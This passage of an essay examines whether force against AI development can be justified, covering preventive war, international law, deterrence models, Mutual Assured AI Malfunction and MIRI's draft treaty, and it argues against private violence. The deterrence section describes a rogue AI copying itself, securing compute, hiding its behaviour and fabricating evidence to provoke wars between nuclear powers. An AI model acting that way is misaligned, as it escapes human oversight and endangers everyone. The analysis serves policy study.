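No higher court can compel a state to obey a ban, so force passes the necessity test more easily once sanctions and diplomacy have failed. Liability is more of a problem. The leader who ordered the project may be liable, and perhaps the senior engineers, but a conscript guarding the site or a family living nearby is not. Even the leader may be dangerous without being clearly culpable. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, describes a hypothetical leader who "truly does not understand the threat" and suggests that an alliance of worried powers could change that leader's incentives.

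A judgment of proportionality has to count the harm from retaliation. If a missile strike kills ten technicians and provokes a nuclear attack on a city, the government that ordered the nuclear attack bears most of the blame, but planners who foresaw it still have to count the deaths in the city. The strike also achieves little if the targeted state rebuilds deeper underground.

### Does imposing a small risk make someone liable?

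Suppose a man points a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a stranger and starts to pull the trigger. Almost everyone would let a passer-by knock the gunman down, although the stranger has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. A training run with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction exposes everyone alive to the same odds. A low probability of harm therefore does not rule out using force against the person who imposes the risk.

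But every motorist imposes some risk of death on strangers, and nobody may drag careful drivers from their cars. The chance that a given journey kills someone is far below 1 per cent. Drivers also have a good reason to travel, accept the same risk from others, and are licensed and insured under rules that the people at risk had some say in. An AI firm falls between the driver and the gunman. It may produce large benefits, but most people at risk live under other governments and had no say in the rules that govern it. The odds of a catastrophe are also disputed, whereas the odds that a revolver fires can be calculated from the number of loaded chambers.

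McMahan discusses a careful driver whose well-maintained car suffers a freak failure and swerves towards a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because she chose a risky activity, while Quong thinks she is not, because she did nothing wrong. They disagree about the moment when the car swerves, and neither view permits shooting her as she leaves the garage. For AI, the same reasoning would mean waiting until a model starts to cause harm, which people who fear superintelligence expect to be too late.

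Treating liability as a matter of degree avoids some of this difficulty. Someone who imposes a serious risk can be liable to inspection, or to an order to stop, long before they are liable to violence. Governments already treat fireworks factories this way. Inspectors may enter without evidence of a crime, but the risk of an explosion does not entitle them to destroy the factory. An AI firm that endangers everyone cannot reasonably object to inspection, even if its staff sincerely believe their model is safe.

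### Preventive war and supreme emergency

Writers on war distinguish preventive force from pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thought Israel's situation in 1967 met that standard. A government training a forbidden model might meet the condition about waiting, but it probably wants wealth or security and doesn't intend to injure anyone.

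The US invasion of Iraq in 2003 led several philosophers to reconsider preventive war. David Luban argued in 2004 that a general right to wage it would make wars much more common, because two rivals could each treat the other's growing strength as grounds for attack. He made an exception only for states threatened by a rogue state, which he identified by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing capacity to do harm.

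Luban's exception does not fit AI well. A peaceful democracy with lax regulators could build a superintelligence as easily as a dictatorship could, and his criteria would rule out preventive war against it. If the criteria were loosened to include any state that might build one, every government could claim to be under threat. That would bring back the general right to preventive war that he rejected.

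Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, also writing in 2004, would permit preventive force if institutions held its users to account. A government would first take its evidence to the UN Security Council, and if the Council refused to act, it could appeal to a coalition of democracies. An impartial body would investigate afterwards, and a government that had acted on false claims would face penalties. This scheme works reasonably well for weapons stockpiles, because inspectors can check whether they exist. After a strike on a data centre, investigators could examine the chips and the code, but they might never learn whether the finished model would have killed anyone.

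In his 2006 work on preventive war, McMahan considers the soldiers such a war would kill. If they have not yet attacked anyone, it is hard to see what makes them liable to be killed. Helping to prepare a wrongful attack may sometimes be enough, but most technicians in a data centre are not preparing an attack.

Walzer's best-known exception is "supreme emergency". He thought Britain could justifiably bomb German cities early in the Second World War, when defeat by the Nazis seemed close and Britain had no other effective weapon, even though the bombing deliberately killed civilians. He did not extend this to the later raids, when Britain was no longer in such danger. The threat must be both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. Human extinction is horrifying enough, but people disagree about whether it is imminent.

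Supreme emergency is also an exception to the rule against deliberately killing civilians, which is more than Yudkowsky's proposal requires. He has to justify preventive strikes on buildings, not attacks meant to terrorise cities. His airstrikes would be conventional, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he calls the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the period since 1945.

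Governments can claim both exceptions too easily. In 2003 the United States presented Iraq as a dangerous regime with weapons of mass destruction, but its inspectors later found no stockpiles. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* compares that war with the 2026 strikes on Iran, which it considers illegal, and warns that "every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available." AI would offer an even more tempting excuse, because a data centre that trains dangerous models may look much like one that serves a bank, and destroying it would also cripple a commercial rival. Some claims of emergency may be true, but these temptations are a strong reason to have someone other than the government making the claim judge it.

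### The law on force between states

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" in their international relations. Carayannis and Draper (2022) write in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* that states now seldom declare war partly because of the Charter. The prohibition has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

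Many lawyers think Article 51 also covers an attack that is imminent. The usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A half-trained AI model would be even harder to describe as an imminent armed attack, since its owners may never intend to attack anyone.

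Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law concentrates on how wars start and are fought, and so neglects how states prepare for war in peacetime. He is concerned with military technology, including AI, whose developers build legal and moral judgements into the software long before anyone uses it in battle. A dangerous civilian training run would fall into a similar gap. That may be a good reason to write new rules for peacetime development, but it does not give states a right to bomb the data centre.

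MIRI's draft treaty is meant to fill the gap in Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It permits any party to take "Protective Actions" where credible evidence shows that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or intends to do so imminently. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes, and they may target states that never joined. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.

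The draft presents this as self-defence under Article 51, but it applies the test of imminence to the start of an AI project rather than to an attack. It also lets one government decide alone, with a council of the parties reviewing the action afterwards, whereas Buchanan and Keohane wanted outside scrutiny before and after. The draft's duty to minimise harm to civilians is "subject to mission requirements", which gives a commander considerable discretion.

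Consent might supply some of the missing authority among states that join. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, although lawyers dispute whether it could do so without the Security Council's authorization. A state that had agreed to similar terms on AI would have less ground to object to a strike, unless it had withdrawn its consent beforehand.

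States must keep the agreements they have made (*pacta sunt servanda*), but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The Convention also voids any treaty that conflicts with one of the most basic norms of international law, and lawyers commonly count the ban on aggression among those norms. MIRI's draft treaty has its parties promise not to call one another's strikes aggression, but that promise would not bind a non-party whose data centre they had destroyed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration.

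The Security Council offers a firmer legal route. It could declare unmonitored work on superintelligence a threat to peace and authorise force against any state that carried it out. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution, so the Council could authorise force against North Korea but not against the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

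International law could change, and McMahan argues that such a change would not always be morally wrong. His example is humanitarian intervention. If states properly adopted a rule that allowed it, an army acting under the rule would be enforcing law, much as police do when they arrest a suspect. A ban on superintelligence could perhaps gain similar authority. But McMahan's argument assumes that the target state is subject to the law, which a state outside the treaty would deny.

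### Lawful force and predictable force

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of its argument depends on a distinction between banditry and force that is predictable and avoidable. He argues that in a state that works well, violence comes from a few known sources, and ordinary people can avoid it by learning and obeying the rules those sources set. The laws may still be terrible, but even a peasant who is unjustly made to hand over two thirds of the harvest knows how to avoid something worse.

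He then asks how far the danger spreads. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would generally leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can set different rules. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks only an international agreement can deal with it. A ban that left data centres legal only in Iceland would not protect anyone, even in cities without data centres.

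He also thinks partial success would achieve little. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would save no one and only slightly delay everyone's death. He concludes that force can help only if it is universal and reliable, which requires states to act together. Some people object that this would take a global tyranny. He replies that some people predicted the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, but governments slowed their spread for decades without one.

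He wants the threat of an airstrike stated plainly so that every government can avoid one. He cites, as a warning, an account in which Hitler misread Britain's polite diplomatic language before invading Poland in 1939. A reader replied that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. If so, plain wording would not have been enough, because Ribbentrop would have misread that too.

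In a more serious reply, also posted beneath *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence but denies that it has to come from the state. For example, the reader thinks Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War of the 1640s was legitimate because Parliament was faithful to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. States can also be the source of arbitrary violence, particularly when they let officials make exceptions to the rules or when they suppress the trust that people need to act together.

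A Russian reader gives a present-day example. By this reader's account, Russian law defines fraud so broadly that it covers almost any business, so officials can choose whom to punish, and trying to obey the law offers little protection. The same reader thinks the Russian state might still enforce an AI ban if its ruler wanted one, because it has already made technology companies block customers who evade its internet controls. A government could therefore succeed in suppressing AI development while also using the ban against whomever it liked.

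These examples show that Yudkowsky relies too heavily on the word "state". Force is predictable when there is a published rule, fair warning, consistent application and a chance to appeal. Working states usually provide these better than anyone else, but they can fail to. Governments can also use legal language to describe force that lacks the substance of law. In *Tehran at High Noon*, Appleton (2026) describes how the White House called the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026 an "extraterritorial law enforcement operation".

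The English example gives much weaker support to private attackers. Parliament was an established assembly with known members and procedures, and it could negotiate and make binding commitments. Even so, the war was enormously destructive and ended in military rule. The reader who raised the example goes further, and neither expects nor hopes that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Parliament's record cannot support extending the argument to a lone attacker, who has no assembly to answer to.

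Yudkowsky's standard is also a stronger argument against airstrikes than he acknowledges. A government can avoid a strike by shutting down its data centre, but a technician on the night shift may have no such choice, and the residents of a city destroyed in retaliation would have none. Arrests and court orders fit his description of avoidable force much better, because the consequences usually fall on the person who breaks the rule.

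### Does belief in extinction imply private violence?

Some critics argue that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would have to support attacks on the people building it. They take this as evidence that the belief is insincere, false or too dangerous to express. Yudkowsky points out that a danger can be real even if someone might use it to argue for violence. He also rejects the inference, because an attack would not prevent the extinction, just as a parent certain that their child has terminal cancer could not cure it by killing puppies.

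The critics go straight from a very large expected loss to the use of force. Of the five premises set out earlier, they do not show that force would reduce the loss or that a private person is entitled to use it, so the charge fails logically. Frightening predictions might still lead some unstable people to violence, but that is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

One reader doubts that slowing AI down would be as useless as Yudkowsky says. If closing a leading laboratory delayed AI by a few months, governments might use that time to agree on a treaty. This is a fair objection to his dismissal of local measures, but it supports only lawful ones, because violence could easily destroy the cooperation that the delay was supposed to allow.

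*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that attacks could raise catastrophic risk. Companies would probably cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats. Governments might move decisions about AI into classified meetings, and China would probably stop dealing with any movement linked to the attacks. Frightened executives might speed up development, hoping that technological superiority would keep them safe. These are predictions rather than findings, and one commenter objects that the wider movement might escape blame if a violent faction kept itself separate enough. The movement would still face considerable risk, because its opponents would have strong reason to ignore the distinction.

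Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A reader who had reviewed the research was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones do not, but only 40 per cent confident that violent ones backfire. Others replied that successful movements hide their violence afterwards, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish results that favour violence. The evidence supports nonviolence, but not strongly enough for the moral argument to rest on it alone.

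One reader worried that saying "terrorism wouldn't work" sounds like permission for terrorism that would work. Yudkowsky has denied meaning that. He referred people to his older argument that the ends do not justify the means among human beings, because people are very good at persuading themselves that a harmful act serves the common good.

The tests for defensive force also count against private attacks. Attacking a company's staff is unnecessary while courts and legislatures can still restrain the company, and the victim gets no warning or hearing. The risk that someone wrongly decides to attack also grows with the number of people judging for themselves. If 100 people each independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an attack was justified, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. Courts make mistakes too, but a defendant can answer the accusation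 and another court can reverse the decision.

### Property destruction as defence of others

Arridge's defence of environmental sabotage is a harder comparison than murder, because the sabotage is not intended to hurt anyone and the argument relies on widely accepted principles of self-defence. Arridge claims that climate change will severely harm many people, and that certain companies knowingly and wrongly contribute to it. Arridge argues that culpable wrongdoers are liable to effective and proportionate defence, and that other people may defend the victims on their behalf. Since destroying a company's property can be both effective and proportionate, Arridge concludes that there is a pro tanto justification for doing so.

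In support, Arridge cites evidence that oil companies understood the greenhouse effect before the public did and lobbied against greener alternatives. Sabotage could help directly, by stopping polluting equipment, or indirectly, by making further investment risky. Arridge leaves open whether any particular act would be justified overall, since it might injure bystanders, raise fuel prices for the poor or turn the public against the cause.

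Much of this seems to apply to AI. Some heads of AI companies have publicly warned that the technology could cause human extinction, so they cannot claim to be unaware of the risk. But Arridge's argument is about companies that are already causing harm. People still disagree about whether a given AI model will cause a catastrophe, and a developer who reasonably thinks that its work reduces the danger is less culpable than an oil company that hides what it knows.

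The argument also depends on sabotage being effective. A broken pipeline carries no oil, and any reduction in emissions helps a little, but if Yudkowsky is right about AI, damaging one data centre has no similar partial benefit. Making investment riskier might not help much either, since governments that consider AI vital to national security could pay for guards and move the work to secret sites. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that hospitals and emergency services may depend on the same computing infrastructure, so an attack on machines could kill patients.

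Arridge answers the worry that sabotage could backfire with historical cases. Some scholars credit sabotage, or the threat of it, with helping the women's suffrage, anti-apartheid and civil rights movements, partly because it made peaceful campaigners look moderate. Other scholars find that violence harms the causes it is meant to help, and Arridge accepts that the question is empirical. Even if sabotage did help those movements, that would tell us little about AI, because they could benefit from partial victories in one country, whereas a ban on superintelligence would need rival governments to cooperate.

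These replies rest on facts that could change, and another problem would remain if they did. Arridge's argument applies only where the saboteur's beliefs about the harm are true, but saboteurs act on their beliefs even when those are false. People who sincerely think that vaccine makers or abortion clinics are killing the innocent could use the same argument to justify sabotage. If everyone may enforce their own conclusions, mistaken people will do so too. That is a good reason to leave seizing servers to the courts, even when the activist may be right about the company.

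### The pacifist case against all force

Some pacifists, like Tolstoy, think it wrong to use violence even to save a life. Others accept self-defence by individuals but oppose war, because it nearly always kills people who have done nothing that would justify killing them, and because governments often start wars based on bad information.

McMahan argues that a common objection to aggression leads to pacifism. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks that aggressive war is wrong because it lets force decide a dispute, but that national defence is permissible. McMahan replies that a country that fights back and wins has also settled the dispute by force. It could have surrendered, or resisted without violence as Gandhi recommended, in the hope of moving the conscience of the aggressor or of outsiders. Anyone who consistently rejects settling disputes by force would therefore have to reject defensive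 war. McMahan thinks pacifism is mistaken, so he concludes that the objection is mistaken too.

Nonviolent pressure could do a good deal to curb reckless AI development. Engineers can refuse to work on a project, employees can publish warnings, and customers can leave. These methods work on people who care about their reputation or conscience, which includes most of the staff of an AI company. Such pressure would not stop someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. If others refused on principle to use force against that person, the victims would be people who had never accepted that principle.

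The narrower objection to war is much harder to dismiss, because a government that bombs a foreign data centre will probably kill people who have threatened nobody.

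## Models of deterrence among firms, individuals and states

A threat that works harms nobody, because nobody has to carry it out. Models of deterrence try to say when a threat should work. The simplest comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice about costs and benefits. In his model, an offender compares the gain from an offence (*g*) with the probability of punishment (*p*) multiplied by the size of the penalty (*f*). The threat of punishment deters the offence if

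*p* × *f* > *g*.

### A firm that saves $50 million

Suppose an AI developer can save $50 million by skipping a safeguard, such as several months of tests to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If regulators have a 10 per cent chance of catching the firm, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it. That threshold falls to $100 million if the chance is 50 per cent and rises to $5 billion if it is 1 per cent. These figures apply if the firm keeps the $50 million even when caught. If a court also takes back the saving, the penalty at a 10 per cent chance need only exceed $450 million.

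Delay raises the penalty needed to deter a firm. If appeals last five years and the firm discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the $500 million penalty has to rise to about $805 million to have the same effect.

In the model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs the government almost nothing, so the cheapest policy seems to be an enormous penalty that is rarely imposed. However, the measured effects of penalties give reason to doubt that detection and penalty size are interchangeable.

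Enormous penalties also fail to deter a firm that cannot pay them. A start-up with $200 million in assets can lose no more than $200 million, however large the fine. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss is $20 million, so skipping the safeguard is still profitable. Regulators would need a better than 25 per cent chance of catching the firm to deter it. The threat of prison can help, because a manager may fear it even when the company has no assets left to lose.

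The problem is much worse if the penalty comes only after a disaster. Suppose skipping the $50 million safeguard adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion, two hundred times the cost of the safeguard. But a firm worth $2 billion can't pay more than it has, so it would expect to lose only $2 million in damages and would skip the safeguard.

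Punishing a firm for skipping tests works better than punishing it for the deaths that result, because an inspector can discover the missing tests before anyone dies. A licence requirement goes further by keeping the model off the market until the firm finishes the tests. This is a mild form of denial, and it works even on a firm about to go bankrupt.

### Attackers who do not fear punishment

Becker's condition cannot hold for someone who expects to die in an attack and doesn't mind, like the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". But some of them may be unwilling to die for an attack that fails, so good security can discourage attackers as well as stop them. Ordinary penalties still deter many of the people an attacker depends on, such as a laboratory supplier who wants to stay out of prison.

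Even an attacker who fears punishment may expect to escape it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, discusses this problem. Satellites and forensic work would probably identify whoever launched a nuclear attack. A sophisticated cyberattack, or a biological weapon whose victims fall ill long after its release, could be much harder to trace, and the attacker could use AI to spread false evidence of who was responsible. As the chance of identification approaches zero, no penalty is large enough to deter the attack.

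The same paper questions whether deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI system outside human control. Such a system might not weigh threats as people do, and once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs might have little effect. This argument goes too far if applied to every AI system with bad goals, because a system that still depends on its developer has a reason to avoid being caught, although it might respond by hiding its behaviour rather than changing it. Generous and colleagues recommend studying such systems on an isolated machine, preparing response teams, and no longer training models on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour.

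Punishment is also no answer to extinction, because no courts would be left to impose it. All these cases call for denial, which is also difficult. Generous and colleagues think that keeping dangerous knowledge from people who use AI "seems impossible at the moment", because users can bypass the safeguards on models, freely downloadable models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and no country controls what others release.

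Denial is easiest before a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a missile strike on a data centre the week after training ends might not destroy every copy. A government could also delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

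### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States can threaten each other's AI projects as well as their cities. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a theory of such threats with former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

The theory begins with the fear of a monopoly on superintelligence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* explains that a state rushing ahead endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI, and can threaten its rivals' survival if it keeps control. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A government that foresees the sabotage should decide that a race for dominance is not worth starting.

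The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would begin by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with training so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, first by cyberattack and then with missiles. They could go further still and threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers are already in this position, whether or not they realise it.

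Nuclear retaliation, the Cold War model for MAIM, follows an attack, whereas a MAIM strike would come before the target had attacked anyone. To deter a government, sabotage must also be very likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a monopoly on superintelligence at $1 trillion and the project costs $100 billion. The project is then worth trying unless rivals have more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Sabotage that usually worked would make the race slower and more dangerous without preventing it.

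For MAIM to keep the peace, rivals have to be able to detect a forbidden project, and everyone has to know what counts as one. The threat must also be believable, and governments must expect sabotage not to lead to a wider war. Critics have challenged all of these conditions.

Large data centres are easy to see, but what happens inside them is much less visible. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes some as the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to protect against military attack. Improvements in algorithms could make them smaller. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 30 in two years.

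Replying to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that rivals do not need perfect information, because spies and intercepted messages can reveal what satellites miss. The argument is plausible for a company with thousands of employees and ordinary office security, but less convincing for a small military project, where a government would probably move the work if it expected sabotage.

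Red lines are harder to define. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. But companies could automate their research gradually, and there may be no clear day when a rival could say they had crossed the line. Generous and colleagues also think states' red lines on AI are unclear, and warn that a lead of only a few months might tempt a rival to strike.

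Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), had earlier argued that a technology is especially hard to control by agreement when its military and civilian uses look alike and it is spread throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to see a great deal to catch cheating, and states fear that inspectors will learn too many other secrets. AI has both features. Saboteurs have the same difficulty because they too need to distinguish a dangerous training run from an ordinary one.

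On the credibility of the threat, Barnett accepts that leaders might refuse to use military force when the time came, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rule on others. This argument applies to a group of states that have already stopped, but not to MAIM, in which each government may be trying to win the race while threatening its rivals for doing the same.

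### Threatening a nuclear power

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. One critic answered with a hypothetical in which Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI is about to kill everyone and threatens to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months.

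The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 per cent. Washington would probably think China was bluffing. It would also fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who saw the method work. It might hide its data centres and speed up its research in the hope of finding a defence. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start a war that might become nuclear.

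Invented figures can show how bad this gamble could be. Suppose the chance of compliance is 1 per cent, the chance that China carries out a rejected threat is 50 per cent, and the chance that such a strike leads to nuclear war is 10 per cent. The ultimatum is then about five times as likely to cause a nuclear war as to win compliance. The strike might destroy some data centres, but the United States has many.

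The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which means stopping someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which means forcing them to do something. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give way in public. An order to dismantle an existing industry is compellence, while a warning to a country thinking of building its first large data centre is closer to deterrence. The critic's argument is much weaker against such a warning.

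A defender of Yudkowsky objected that he was only describing how to enforce a treaty. This matters because a state that has accepted the same limits is making a reciprocal demand, and complying with it would not suggest that the state could demand anything it liked. Another reader pointed out that states mostly enforce treaties through sanctions, or by ceasing to comply themselves, rather than by war. A treaty also does not help with a nuclear power that never joins, which would face much the same threat as in Xi's imaginary ultimatum, but from more governments.

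The critic had three further objections. First, a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also be willing to spend enormous sums on safety research and cut off a defiant country's chips, which would be better options than bombing. Second, the critic thought such threats morally wrong. A small country such as Uganda, for example, could face bombing under a treaty it had never signed because it tried to build an AI to cure a disease. Third, an AI system with the goal of harming humanity could fabricate evidence of secret data centres to get nuclear powers to fight over them. That is speculative, but people could fabricate the same evidence, and a low threshold for military action would reward them for doing so.

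American analysts have started to discuss these options seriously. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close or already exists. AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The paper recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington could block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China builds AGI first.

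The passages that attracted attention concern sabotage. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes discusses infiltration and cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are his last option and the one most likely to lead to escalation. The recommendations are for a rehearsal and new diplomatic channels with China, although TechRadar's headline makes the discussion sound like a call to attack. Stokes later said agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such a strike.

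Other parts of the report weaken the case for striking at all. CNAS does not think that AGI would automatically give either country dominance, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. It finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. It also warns that there may be no clear or observable moment when AGI arrives. If CNAS is right, states have less reason to strike under MAIM, because the feared monopoly may never come and rivals might not recognise it if it did.

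*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Communist Party-run newspaper Global Times, responded that the idea was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also presented the report as evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had turned into fantasies of force. Newspapers do not decide whether China retaliates, and governments have reason to sound defiant beforehand. But the editorial did treat a proposal for an exercise as a sign of hostile intent, which is roughly what the ultimatum argument would predict. A Chinese government that shared this view would find it hard to back down publicly.

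The Intercept (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in March 2026. Iranian state television justified the strikes by saying the centres supported the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". TechRadar writes that the strikes knocked American military systems offline, but when The Intercept reported on them, outsiders did not know whether they had hindered any army, or even whether the data centres served military customers. The strikes show that a state will attack such sites once a war has begun, but they are much weaker evidence of how China or the United States would respond to a strike in peacetime.

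### What the draft treaty adds

The MIRI draft treaty keeps the threat of sabotage and tries to supply the conditions that MAIM lacks. It sets numerical limits on training that are public in advance. Any unauthorised run above them counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accused government cannot defend itself by claiming another purpose. This makes the red line clearer, but it also means that a careless laboratory is treated the same as a determined violator, although the treaty's technical body could approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

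To find violations, Scher and colleagues would combine national intelligence with records of chip sales, monitoring of electricity use and inspectors inside the large data centres. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking them is more feasible than it sounds.

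Whistleblowers would receive asylum, and contracts that forbade them to speak would be void. These protections would be more useful against large projects. If each person has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is about 92 per cent for a project with 500 staff and about 5 per cent for one with ten. Scher and colleagues accept that a small team with a new method and ordinary hardware might escape notice.

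A government that suspected another of cheating on the treaty would raise its concern formally. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the treaty's executive council could order an inspection of the suspected site, with access within 24 hours. Each country could be inspected this way up to 20 times a year. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military action.

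A serious weakness of this procedure is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, since the council would at first consist of those two countries and an inspection would need the consent of both. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects and leaving their intelligence agencies free to investigate. But if the two most important members disagreed, they would again have to rely on spying and threats.

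A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain open to attack if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms remove most of the advantage of leaving, though they may also discourage some governments from joining.

| What has to be in place | Sabotage without a treaty | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Each rival sets its own and may keep it secret | Published limits on training and chips |
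| Detection | Spying | Spying, inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Chance to correct a mistake | None guaranteed | A reply within days, then a possible inspection |
| Assurance for a state that stops | Its own guess about what rivals are doing | Regular evidence that rivals have stopped too |
| Political agreement | None | The United States, China and eventually nearly everyone else |
| Effect on ordinary AI work | Little, until a strike hits shared services | Limits on training, research and chips until the danger has passed, possibly for decades |

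The main attraction of sabotage without a treaty is that it needs far less political agreement. But it requires better work from intelligence agencies, and more calm from leaders who may have only hours to interpret what the agencies tell them. A mistaken strike could also do wide damage because, as UNIDIR points out, the same data centres handle both military and civilian work. The treaty would reduce the occasions for such mistakes, but it depends on agreement that it cannot produce, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

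### Reassurance and resilience

A threat works only if complying with it is safe. A government that stops its AI project for fear of sabotage gains little if its rival continues in secret. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer to cooperate. As supporters of a race see the choice, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does.

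Suppose the threat of sabotage reduces the score for racing alone from 4 to below 3. A country that expects its rival to hold back then does better by holding back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, which scores 2, than by holding back, which scores 0. The threat therefore makes mutual restraint possible but not certain, because the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. This is a strong argument for inspections, even among governments confident in their ability to sabotage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the philosophers who wrote the paper, reject the original scores because they think racing endangers the winner too.

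Fear of future domination can start a war even when both sides would prefer peace. As the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995, a rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is strong enough. A declining rival may therefore prefer to fight at once.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They see two main obstacles. The rewards of breaking the promise might become enormous once the country had powerful AI, and its leaders or their intentions might change before then. Making the promise publicly would help only a little, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Some of the measures they consider would change the AI itself, for example by writing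 respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that governs a model's behaviour.

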